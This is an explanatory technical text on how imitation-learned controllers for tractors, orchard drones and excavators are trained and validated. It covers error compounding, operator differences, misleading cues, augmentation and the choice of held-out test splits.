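# Validating imitation-learned controllers for tractors, drones and other field machines

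## Learned controllers on field machines and how they are tested

An imitation-learned controller is a program that operates a machine by reproducing what an expert did in similar situations. The expert is usually a person at the controls, but sometimes another program. Engineers are building such controllers for tractors, excavators, forestry cranes and orchard drones, partly because skilled operators are scarce and partly because much of their skill is hard to put into rules. For example, most tractor drivers can show how far to steer around a drooping branch, but few people could write it down.

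*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces imitation learning for automated driving to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Testing such controllers is still difficult. An engineer can check a colleague's steering rule for mistakes by reading it, but an imitation-learned controller contains no such rule, only a great many numbers fitted to recordings. Engineers therefore have to rely largely on tests to decide whether to trust it, although every kind of test misses something.

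### From recorded driving to commands at the wheels

A grower wants a small tractor to mow between rows of apple trees without a driver. Engineers mount a camera on the bonnet and connect a computer to the steering-angle sensor. An operator then mows as usual while the computer stores the camera image and the steering angle ten times a second. A recording like this, of an expert doing the task, is called a demonstration. It contains what the sensors registered and what the expert commanded at each moment.

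*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a very small version of the same procedure. A person drove an orchard robot by remote control, using one joystick button to start recording and another to stop. The software saved each image with the current steering command. The driver deliberately started off the centre line, or at an angle to it, to record the commands that brought the robot back into line. The images were later sorted into two classes, "turn left" and "turn right". The training set held 143 images, which at ten a second would be about 14 seconds of driving. The experiment was exploratory, but a larger project would use much the same recording controls, offset starts and pairing of images with commands.

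Next comes the policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings into commands. Imitation learning is the general name for training a policy to reproduce an expert's actions, and behaviour cloning is its simplest form: supervised prediction of the expert's action from the observation. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break it into four steps. Engineers collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (often a neural network), choose a measure of disagreement with the expert, and adjust the policy's numbers until the disagreement is small. With squared error as the measure, the quantity to minimise is

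$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\pi_\theta(x_i)-u_i\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th camera image, $u_i$ the operator's steering angle at that moment, $\pi_\theta(x_i)$ the policy's steering angle for that image, $N$ the number of images and $\theta$ the policy's adjustable parameters. If the operator steered 4 degrees left and the policy gives 1 degree left, that image adds 9 to the sum. The formula does not include the positions of the trees, so a 3-degree error adds 9 whether the machine is in the middle of a wide row or beside a trunk.

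The trained policy runs on the tractor, where it receives a camera image and outputs a steering angle. An ordinary steering controller compares that angle with the sensor's reading and opens a hydraulic valve to turn the wheels until the two agree. As the tractor moves, the camera takes another image from the new position and the cycle repeats. A rollout is one run of the policy in control of a real or simulated machine.

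The training images were all taken where the operator had driven, but during a rollout the policy's steering determines where the next image is taken. Small errors can therefore add up and take the tractor to positions that no demonstration covers.

Training with interventions is one remedy. A supervisor walks behind the tractor with a remote control and takes over when it heads for a trunk. The computer records the supervisor's actions, and the engineers add them to the demonstrations, retrain the controller and send the tractor out again. Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, trained a drone this way, with the policy controlling only its turning rate. The method is a variant of DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), in which, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the expert supplies the right action for the states the robot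 visited, including those where it was doing fine. Recording only interventions is much less work, but the data then depend on the supervisor, since a cautious person takes over earlier and more often than a relaxed one.

A machine's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the mowing tractor, these might be apple rows at least 3.5 metres apart, slopes under 10 per cent, daylight, no standing water, a speed of at most 5 kilometres an hour, and nobody in the row except a trained supervisor. A test result means little until somebody has written down these conditions, because a success rate always applies to a particular set of conditions.

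### Where the learning sits in real machines

A tractor may rely heavily on machine learning without being steered by an imitation-learned policy. In the more conventional design, a neural network handles only perception, such as marking which parts of the image are ground, trunk or person, or estimating where there is free space. A hand-written path follower then computes the steering from that output and a planned line. In the other design, the policy outputs the commands directly, without a planned line.

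When perception and path following are separate, engineers can test the perception network on images in which people have marked the trees, and test the path follower with perfect inputs. A policy that goes straight from image to steering angle cannot be tested in parts this way. If it steers into a trunk, the engineers may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the trunk or detected it and steered badly.

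Some research systems combine a learned policy with conventional components. *FlowRow* (Bajpai, Pradalier and Aravecchia, 2026) trains a policy that receives the last four images from a depth camera, together with the distance and direction of a goal, and proposes 32 short paths. A hand-written score picks the path with the best mix of clearance from the crop and progress to the goal. The machine then follows that path using a pure-pursuit controller, a standard geometric method that steers towards a point a little way ahead. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated field's layout. It produced all 178 demonstrations, 64 of them recoveries from a start off the track. *Autonomous Crop Manipulation* (Kim, 2026) relies more on learning. It uses an end-to-end policy, trained on demonstrations from a handheld cutting gripper, to harvest peppers in an outdoor field.

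Manufacturers' own documents suggest that the machines they sell are more conventional. John Deere (2025) announced a 16-camera kit that lets its large 8R and 9R tractors till without an operator. The company linked the kit to guidance products that farmers already use, including AutoPath, which lays out guidance lines, and AutoTrac Turn Automation, which handles turns. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), Deere's Michael Porter says the farmer pulls into a previously mapped field, sets the tillage, adjusts the tool and leaves. John Deere's *Autonomy will support Deere customers across agriculture, construction, and commercial landscaping* (2025) attributes the machines' navigation to computer vision, AI and cameras. Neither release mentions demonstrations or imitation. The descriptions fit learned perception working alongside conventional guidance,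 but this is an inference because Deere does not explain the system's internals there.

Orchard machines are at an earlier stage. Deere's orchard tractor carries seven cameras and three lidars (laser scanners). AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits* lists its autonomy kit as available in "limited quantities in 2026". Hexagon plans to sell a camera-based steering system for vineyards and orchards from 2027 (Morrison, 2026, *Hexagon targets satellite blind spots with vision-based vineyard steering*). Kubota and its partner Agtonomy were still running a pilot in October (Martin, 2026, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*).

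Two younger companies are closer to learned control. Bonsai Robotics automates orchard machinery such as almond shakers. In *How We're Building the World's Most Advanced AI for Outdoor Autonomy* (2026), the company reports that it has more than 45 deployed vehicles and has developed a model that predicts actuator commands. But it describes using that model on heavy machines as something still to come, and it gives the most detail about perception.

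It is harder to tell whether Bedrock Robotics trained its excavator model by imitation. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) reported that the company's excavators were digging with nobody in the cab on sites in Texas and Nevada, and Bedrock attributes their perception, planning and execution to one end-to-end learned model. In a job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer*, Bedrock asks for someone to "design, train, validate, and launch models for behavior cloning and reinforcement learning". The construction magazine ENR, reporting on autonomous machines at Sundt, a contractor that uses Bedrock's excavators, quotes an account of several experienced operators teaching "how a human does that task". Imitation probably plays some part, but Bedrock's account of the deployed model does not mention it. None of these manufacturers has stated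 that a tractor it sells steers by an imitation-learned policy.

### How fields differ from roads and factories

A factory robot works in a place built around it. Gammelli and colleagues describe the production line as designed to allow no surprises. A road is less orderly, but it has lanes and signs, and a company can collect more recordings on any day of the year by sending out more cars. An orchard lacks such markings, and a company cannot collect more recordings there whenever it wants.

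Data are scarce because there are few machines and they are on private land. Bonsai Robotics says that most equipment owners see sensors on their machinery as a risk to productivity, and that a developer needs the data from those sensors before it can offer them a working product. The company addressed this by fitting sensors to existing machines and letting the operators drive as usual, according to its *Why Agriculture Is the Ideal Proving Ground for Autonomous Robots*.

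Short seasons also make testing harder. The critical windows at planting and harvest may last only five to fifteen days, according to Ubergizmo's *The Future of Farming* (2025). A team that finds a fault on the last day of a ten-day harvest can repair it in a week but must then wait most of a year to test the repair in the same conditions.

Field conditions also change. Weeds and new shoots narrow the row between May and August, and loose soil makes the wheels slip, so wheel rotation no longer gives the distance travelled. Conditions and practices also differ between farms. *Autonomous tractor tested this planting season* (Farm Progress, 2019) describes an early trial by the company Sabanto. Shane Bristol, a Nebraska farmer, said in the article that practices change "every 100 miles". The Sabanto team had not dealt with heavy crop residue like that on Bristol's irrigated land, and had to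 adjust the planter's row cleaners and planting depth. Unlike a car, which should touch nothing, an almond harvester has to push through hanging branches but must not push into the trunk behind them.

A tractor turns and stops differently with a mower than with a sprayer, and its handling changes again as the spray tank empties. A hundred good runs with the mower are therefore weak evidence of how the controller will perform with the sprayer. The implement may also come from a different company than the automation. Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026) reports a Verdant sprayer working behind tractors that Sabanto automated.

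Most tractor guidance relies on satellite positioning, which works less well in orchards because dense canopy blocks or distorts the signals. This is a large part of the appeal of cameras, though they do not remove the dependence on satellites altogether. The robot in Bajpai and colleagues' orchard trials planned its local path from a depth camera but still used a high-precision satellite receiver to work out where its goal was.

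People matter most in the recordings but rarely appear in them. Construction sites are busier than orchards, and Bedrock's chief technology officer told Oitzman that its excavators work around people and have to react when water trucks drive up. In an orchard row, a tractor may meet nobody for days. If a worker steps in front of it at random, once in a hundred hours on average, thirty hours of demonstrations have about a 74 per cent chance of containing no such moment. A policy trained on demonstrations without one has no example of what to do.

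### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish between verifying a machine, which means checking it against its written specification, and validating it, which means finding out whether it suits its real use. If the specification says that a mowing tractor must stop within two metres of losing its camera image, a tester can verify this by covering the lens and measuring how far the tractor travels before it stops. Validating the tractor means finding out whether it can get through a particular grower's orchard in wet grass in May without scraping bark off the trees. A tractor can pass verification but fail validation if the specification left something out, such as the wet grass.

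Learned policies are hard to verify because nobody has written a specification for the steering. The demonstrations take its place, but they cover only what happened during recording. Developers therefore have to rely more on validation.

Certification is a written statement by a named party that a specific product meets specific requirements. Depending on the law and the machine, the manufacturer may certify the product itself or may need an independent body to do it. The certificate covers only the product it lists, so it may no longer apply once the policy is retrained.

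For the mowing tractor, the work runs in roughly this order:

1. The engineers examine the demonstrations to learn which operators, rows, seasons and mistakes they contain.
2. With the tractor parked, they run the policy on recordings kept out of training and compare its commands with the operator's.
3. In simulation the policy steers a modelled tractor through modelled rows, where its errors have consequences but break nothing.
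4. Field trials put it on the real machine under a supervisor, and from the count of failures the testers compute a confidence bound, a limit on the true failure rate that is right in a stated share of cases.
5. Since ordinary trials seldom include a person crouching behind a trunk or low sun on wet leaves, the testers go looking for such conditions or stage them.
6. They check the run-time monitor, a separate component that watches the policy or its inputs, by provoking the faults that ought to make it stop the tractor.
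7. A safety case sets out the argument, with all this evidence behind it, that the tractor is acceptably safe for the stated use.
8. Last, the manufacturer or an independent body certifies whatever the applicable law and standards require.

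## What a small and varied set of demonstrations can teach

A cloned policy may agree with the operator at almost every moment of the recordings and still fail to reach the end of a row, because small steering errors add up during a rollout. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much worse a policy can do in a rollout than on the recordings. Much of the later theory is about refining their result or finding ways around it.

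### How errors build up over a run

Take a run of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 (all well) and 1 (as bad as it can be). Let $p_t$ be the chance that, in the situation the expert has reached at step $t$, the policy would choose a different action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these chances, so that they add up to $T\varepsilon$. Up to its first mistake the policy's run is the same as the expert's and costs nothing extra. The chance that the first mistake falls at step $t$ is at most $p_t$. From then on the tractor may be in a place that no demonstration covers, so the proof assumes a cost of 1 for each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left:

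$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of the run's length because a longer run gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and more time for each mistake to do harm. At 10 Hz (ten commands a second), one minute of driving is 600 steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, or one disagreement per thousand steps, the bound is 360 out of a possible 600.

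That is a worst case. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the first one always loses the row for good, the average loss is about 149 steps, and the policy goes astray in 45 per cent of runs. Most steering errors are much easier to recover from. Still, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, so in some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of the run's length.

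The same paper introduced DAgger and derived a bound suited to interactive training. If a policy has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert drives from then on. With $u=1$, the bound for the one-minute run is 0.6 instead of 360, up to constants. If the expert needs three seconds at full cost to bring the tractor back, $u$ is 30 and the bound is 18. If a wrong action can drive the tractor into a tree trunk and end the run, $u$ may be close to 600, which brings the bound back to about 360.

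The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of interactive training. The 0.6 is based on an error rate of one in a thousand in the policy's own situations, which include crooked headings and near misses and are harder to get right. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, so a person could spend a long time walking behind the tractor.

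A few rounds of correction can help. In *I3L* (2026), three people of differing experience corrected a robot arm that was learning to hang mugs, each for three rounds of 25 runs. Their cumulative intervention rates fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent. The differences between the people were at least as large as the improvement, so an intervention rate may partly reflect the operator.

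### Long runs, continuous steering and low-level control

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the performance gap between a policy and the expert can grow only linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of the run, without any interactive training. Their result applies to training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the action the expert chose. The proof requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one network is used at every step, and that this network can represent the expert exactly. If the total penalty for a run has a fixed ceiling, the gap does not depend on length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policies did no worse on longer tasks.

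Few operators are that consistent, and steering adds another difficulty. A policy can choose "turn left" exactly as the expert did, but if the expert steered 4.2 degrees, the policy's angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small errors can grow exponentially. For example, if a deviation grows by 1 per cent at every step and the controller runs at 10 Hz, one millimetre becomes 39 centimetres in a minute.

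These bad cases look harmless at first because the machine settles after a disturbance, both on its own and with the expert driving. But the learner has too few demonstrations to tell which of two possible machines it has, a little like not knowing whether the spray tank is full. Each machine has its own expert, whose corrections steady it but would destabilise the other. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the two machines.

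The theorem need not apply to policies that commit to a sequence of actions at a time or draw at random from a range of plausible actions. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which is a good reason for the offset starts in the kiwifruit recordings and for FlowRow's recovery demonstrations. The spread matters even more for a machine in which small disturbances tend to grow, because in the worst case no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can avoid exponential growth in error.

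Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that noise can supply the variety missing from a set of demonstrations. Engineers add small random disturbances to the expert's commands during recording, so the demonstrations include corrections that would otherwise never occur. In an orchard, they have to choose disturbances large enough to be informative but small enough that the machine doesn't hit the trees.

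Other guarantees depend on a low-level controller beneath the policy. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) assume controllers that pull the machine back towards each demonstrated path. In their simulation of a drone moving in a vertical plane, a policy trained on one demonstration with such controllers and added training noise did better than one trained on ten demonstrations with neither. Zhang and colleagues proved that committing to sequences of actions prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system beneath the policy is stable on its own. On a robot arm, a controller that tracks commanded positions can provide this stability.

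Whether a field machine meets the theorems' requirements depends on what the policy commands. The mowing tractor's steering controller only holds the wheels at a set angle. If the wheels are straight but the heading is off by 2 degrees, the tractor drifts about 3.5 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels, and no lower-level controller corrects the drift. FlowRow's policy proposes paths, and a separate path follower steers the machine back towards the chosen one. This is closer to what the theorems require, although the path follower does not correct a badly chosen path.

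### When operators disagree

Suppose a broken branch lies in the middle of a wide row. Half the operators steer 10 degrees left around it and half steer 10 degrees right. If the policy steers at angle $a$, its average squared error is $\tfrac12(a-10)^2+\tfrac12(a+10)^2=a^2+100$. This is smallest at $a=0$, so the policy with the lowest training error drives straight into the branch.

Diffusion policies, which generate an action by refining random noise, can reproduce either choice of side instead of averaging the two, but they may still switch sides from one moment to the next. Block and colleagues note that a human operator commits to a side, so each action depends on earlier ones as well as on the current view. A policy that receives only the latest image has no record of those earlier actions.

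Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested imitation learning on simulated robot arms. They wrote a scripted demonstrator that, like a human, followed narrow paths, stuck to a plan, varied its strategy between runs and sometimes made a mistake and recovered. The script produced fresh demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time, half a second's worth, did well.

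When the demonstrator drew a new plan at every step, the gap shrank but did not close, so broken commitments probably explain only part of it. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) matched the performance of action chunking by training policies to act on delayed observations instead. Both methods slow the controller's reactions, and at 5 kilometres an hour the mowing tractor covers 0.7 metres in half a second.

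Operators also differ in speed. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that different paths are often worth keeping as distinct strategies, while different speeds along the same path mostly add noise. When they removed the speed differences from their training data, performance improved by 15 per cent, as much as it would have with 2.5 times the pre-training data.

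Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of operator skill in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, they trained policies on up to 100 demonstrations from two experienced operators, two inexperienced ones, or a mixture. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds, the inexperienced operators had to supply 1.55 times as many demonstrations as the experienced ones for the same success rate. With 100 seconds allowed, the ratio fell to 1.11, because most of the difference came from the policies copying the inexperienced operators' slowness. In the other task, moving a can, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

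Mixing demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced operators made them less useful than they were separately. Had they stayed as useful, a half-and-half set for the nut task would have needed 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a set from experienced operators alone. It needed 13 per cent more than that, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 21. At 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies from the mixed set succeeded in 47 per cent of runs, against 52 per cent for those from inexperienced operators alone. The policies received exact object positions instead of images, and only four operators took part, so the 13 per cent figure should not be applied to tractors. But a team cannot assume that adding a second driver's recordings will improve the policy.

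Varied paths sometimes help. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), three people recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of path variety. Variety helped policies that were still weak at a task, apparently because it covered more starting positions, but hurt those that had nearly mastered it. With larger datasets, consistent demonstrations worked better. Each policy had 40 test runs, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and only the larger differences are meaningful.

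It helps to store the operator's identity with each recording. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, trained one T-shirt-folding policy on everyone's demonstrations, each labelled with its operator. At test time, changing the label made the same policy fold in the style of an operator who averaged 59 seconds a shirt or of one who took 205 seconds and folded less neatly. Without such labels, a tractor policy may drive like different operators in different rows, depending on who recorded the demonstrations in similar-looking rows.

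### Hidden information and misleading cues

An operator remembers where an irrigation pipe lies just under the grass and slows down for it, but in the camera image that stretch looks like any other. If the pipe lies under one place in twenty, and the operator drives at 1 kilometre an hour there and 5 elsewhere, a policy trained with squared error learns to drive at the average, 4.8, everywhere. More recordings of the same kind only bring its speed closer to that average.

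*RAIL* (2026) shows that a policy can copy an expert perfectly if, given what the policy observes, the expert's extra information doesn't affect the expert's action. Programmed experts such as FlowRow's, which knew the simulated field's full layout, can easily break this condition. To meet it, engineers can give the policy another sensor or a map of the pipes, or restrict the expert to the information the policy will have.

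A policy can also have the right information and use the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera in a car shows the road and a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the lamp predicts braking very well, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. The policy learns to brake when the lamp is on. When the policy is driving, nobody has pressed the brake, so the lamp stays off and the car does not stop.

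Information about the recent past can have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies that differed only in whether they received the car's earlier positions. The policy that received them predicted held-out recordings better, but it had 6.5 collisions and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other policy.

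More data may not fix this. Park and Levine found that adding history could make their policies perform worse in use, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, although those policies fitted the demonstrations more closely. They suggest that the policy may largely repeat its previous action, or that the extra inputs may give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. In another experiment, they gave policies identical information and changed only the numerical scale of some inputs. Training and validation scores were almost indistinguishable, but task success differed substantially.

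Tractors have many such cues. A stationary tractor is usually still stationary a tenth of a second later, so a policy that receives the tractor's speed as an input may learn never to set off. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this inertia problem in driving and calls the whole family of errors "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Each instance has so far needed either its own fix or laborious questioning of the expert, as in DAgger.

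Images of crops also contain irrelevant cues that a policy can learn to rely on. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier pepper-harvesting policy by Kim, Silwal and Kantor succeeded in only 28.95 per cent of attempts. Its developers mainly blamed the policy's reliance on irrelevant parts of the image.

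### Images, rows, orchards and seasons

Three hours of mowing at ten images a second produce 108,000 images. If two operators recorded them in one orchard over three days in May, with one run in each of 60 rows, the relevant sample size could be the number of images, runs, days, operators, orchards or seasons, depending on the question. The images provide a lot of information about how those rows looked on those days, but they cover only one orchard in one season.

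Neighbouring images are nearly identical. Foster and colleagues explain that the standard error bound for behaviour cloning shrinks with the number of demonstrations but not with their length, because the steps within a demonstration depend on one another. Rows from the same afternoon also share the light, the height of the grass and the driver's mood. Test data should therefore come from other days and orchards, not just other images.

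Experiments with robot arms support judging a set of demonstrations by how many places it covers. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Success in new surroundings rose roughly as a power of the number of training environments and objects. Extra demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 for each pairing of an environment with an object. With 32 such pairings and 50 demonstrations in each, policies reached about 90 per cent success in new places with new objects.

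Later results mostly support this. Shi and colleagues built three pre-training sets of equal size from a large collection of robot recordings. The first came from a random tenth of the settings, such as kitchen counters, the second from the tenth of tasks most relevant to the test, and the third from a tenth of the recordings of every task. After identical further training, the policies scored an average of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46, respectively, over four real tasks. The third set gave the best results although it contained fewer examples of the skills in the test.

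*HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, with the number of samples held fixed. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), the success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 44.2 per cent with two training rooms to 57.4 per cent with eight.

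Simply adding more demonstrations has helped less reliably. In the simulated tasks of *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often failed to rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. The usual suspected cause is some other difference between the larger and smaller sets, so Park and Levine drew both from the same scripted source, four times for each size. On one task, 50,000 demonstrations gave slightly but significantly worse policies than 10,000, and on another 30,000 did worse than 10,000. Networks four times as large did not remove the effect. The cause is unknown, and no orchard team will have 50,000 demonstrations soon, but these results show that a bigger dataset is not by itself evidence of a better policy.

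All of this evidence comes from robot arms and hands, mostly indoors. For a mower, the nearest equivalent of a new room is a new orchard, although one orchard may change as much between May and August as two orchards differ in May. If a company has time to record 1,600 row-length demonstrations, the evidence favours 50 in each of 32 orchards over 400 in each of four. The company can do this in one summer if enough growers agree. But each site has only one spring a year, so the dataset will usually cover fewer seasons than orchards.

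### Altering the images

Real variety is slow to collect, so engineers often add it by altering the recorded images and keeping the commands. Hattori and colleagues developed DRAIL, a version of this method for crops. A person marks the relevant region, such as the tomato and its pot, in the first image of each demonstration, and software tracks it through the rest. Inside that region, DRAIL makes changes that should not affect the right action, such as recolouring the tomato or adding leaves. Outside it, DRAIL overlays strong random textures that make the background useless as a cue.

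They trained policies on 40 demonstrations for each of two harvesting tasks with artificial vegetables, and on 23 for reaching towards the most damaged leaf of a real lettuce. In the original harvesting scenes, all versions succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, so a test there would hardly have told them apart. The tests with changed vegetables and backgrounds, or with different lettuces, gave these success counts:

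| Test | Crop and background altered | Crop only | Background only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, goal 1 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Tomato, goal 2 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Carrot, goal 1 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Carrot, goal 2 | 9/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Lettuce, right leaf | 12/15 | 10/15 | 8/15 | 7/15 |
| Lettuce, right position | 11/15 | 7/15 | 6/15 | 6/15 |

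The differences in the harvesting results are too large to be luck, but the designers had partly prepared for the tomato test by recolouring the training tomatoes yellow-green or orange before testing on orange and yellow ones. The lettuce result is a fairer test of unforeseen variation, but it is weaker evidence because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 12 against 7 about one time in eight if the policies with full augmentation and with none were equally good at choosing the leaf.

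Augmentation also requires knowing which image changes leave the correct action the same. A tomato's colour does not affect how the gripper should close, but it matters if the robot must pick only ripe fruit. Because each altered image keeps its original command, augmentation cannot show the policy what an operator would have done in mud, on a slope or half a metre off the line.

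## Testing on held-out demonstrations

The cheapest test of a policy uses recorded demonstrations instead of the machine. Engineers set some demonstrations aside before training, then run the trained policy on those images and compare its commands with the operator's. Because the images are already recorded, the policy's commands don't affect the next image, and errors cannot build up as they do in a rollout.

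### From recordings to an error

Suppose the operator steered at 4, 0 and −2 degrees in three images, and the policy gives 1, 0 and −3. The errors are 3, 0 and 1 degrees, so the mean absolute error is about 1.3 degrees. Many policies output several actions at a time, and Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, uses a form that covers those as well:

$$E=\frac{1}{N\,H\,J}\,\sum_{i,\,k,\,m}\left|\hat u_{ikm}-u_{ikm}\right|$$

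$N$ is the number of images, $H$ the number of steps the machine carries out before the policy plans again, and $J$ the number of commands at each step, such as one per joint. The sum runs over every image $i$, step $k$ and command $m$, where $\hat u$ is the policy's command and $u$ is the expert's. Errors grow as the policy predicts further ahead, so a policy that replans every 100 steps will usually have a larger error than one that replans every 24, even if both drive equally well. If a tractor policy commands both speed and steering, each needs a separate error, because averaging degrees with kilometres per hour is meaningless.

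Engineers often report the validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out recordings, instead of the error in the policy's actions. The two measures are much the same for a policy that predicts actions directly, but they differ for a diffusion policy. During training, the software adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise. The loss is the error in this prediction, averaged over noise levels from slight to heavy. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, and the loss does not measure the quality of the resulting actions.

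Cowling compared held-out loss with action error on 700 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. In the main set of diffusion runs, the held-out loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its value at the first checkpoint. Meanwhile, the action error stayed level in runs trained on few demonstrations and fell by up to 29 per cent in runs trained on many. An engineer who stopped training when the loss began to rise would have stopped a tenth of the way through. According to Cowling, the network increasingly memorises the training actions. This makes it worse at removing noise from an unseen action sequence, but the full series of denoising steps still ends at a memorised action that suits the situation.

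### Choosing what to hold out

At 5 kilometres an hour and ten images a second, the mowing tractor takes a picture every 14 centimetres. If the engineers pick a tenth of the images at random for testing, 99 per cent of the test images will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A policy could then score well by finding the most similar training image and repeating its steering angle. This is called data leakage, because the training data contains information about the test set.

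Splitting related images between training and validation can greatly inflate the validation score. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a wheat-head detector scored 80.0 out of 100 on randomly chosen validation images but 61.5 on a separate test set. When the researchers kept related images on the same side of the split, the validation score fell to 70.0 and the test score was 62.5. The detector performed about as well on the test set as before, but the gap between the two scores shrank from 18.5 points to 7.5.

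Keeping each recording entirely in training or entirely in validation is still not enough if the machine visits the same field twice. Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, tested networks that label the ground ahead rather than steer, using images from farm machinery in Korean paddies and dry fields. The dataset's own split keeps recordings whole, but separate recordings cover the same plots. Under that split, a network using near-infrared images scored 0.339 at marking the edge of a paddy, where 1 is perfect overlap, while one using colour scored 0.009. When training and validation used different sites, the near-infrared score was 0.015.

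Those two near-infrared scores come from different images, so the difference between them overstates the leak. On the 322 images in both tests, training on the site raised the near-infrared score by 0.067 on average (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.135) but did not raise the colour score. A buyer who relied on the published split might therefore have paid for a second camera that mostly helped the network recognise the site.

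The effect of a leak can also be small. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026) maps wheat from satellite images and reports an accuracy of 78.8 per cent with a random split and 75.4 per cent with whole areas held out. The engineers can't know whether the effect is large or small in their own data until they have tried both kinds of split.

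Holding out whole areas has its critics. Kang cites work by Wadoux and colleagues, who found it far too pessimistic for estimating a map's accuracy across a region that the samples already cover. Kang replies that a machine sold to new farms does meet unsampled places. Both are right about their own case, so the split should follow from the claim the engineers want to make. For the mowing tractor:

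| Held out | What the error estimates | What training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | Performance between images a few centimetres apart | Almost everything |
| Whole rows | Other rows on the same days | Orchard, weather, grass height, operators |
| Days | Another day at about the same time of year | Orchard, season, usually operators |
| Operators | Agreement with a new driver | Orchard and season |
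| Orchards | A new orchard in a season already recorded | Season and machine |
| Seasons | A time of year, or a year, not yet recorded | Orchard and machine |

The splits can be combined. A claim about new orchards in a new spring needs test recordings from orchards and a spring that are both absent from the training set.

In *IL-ACT*, Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues (2026) split an excavator's recordings by date. They used seven of the 15 dates for training, two for validation, three for testing and three for a stress test. Engineers use validation recordings to choose between versions of a controller, so the final performance estimate should come from test recordings they did not use to make that choice.

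The operator split is the hardest to interpret. If the held-out driver takes wider turns, the error rises even when the policy drives well. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared offline errors with the performance of real robot arms. The agreement was weaker and less consistent when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations.

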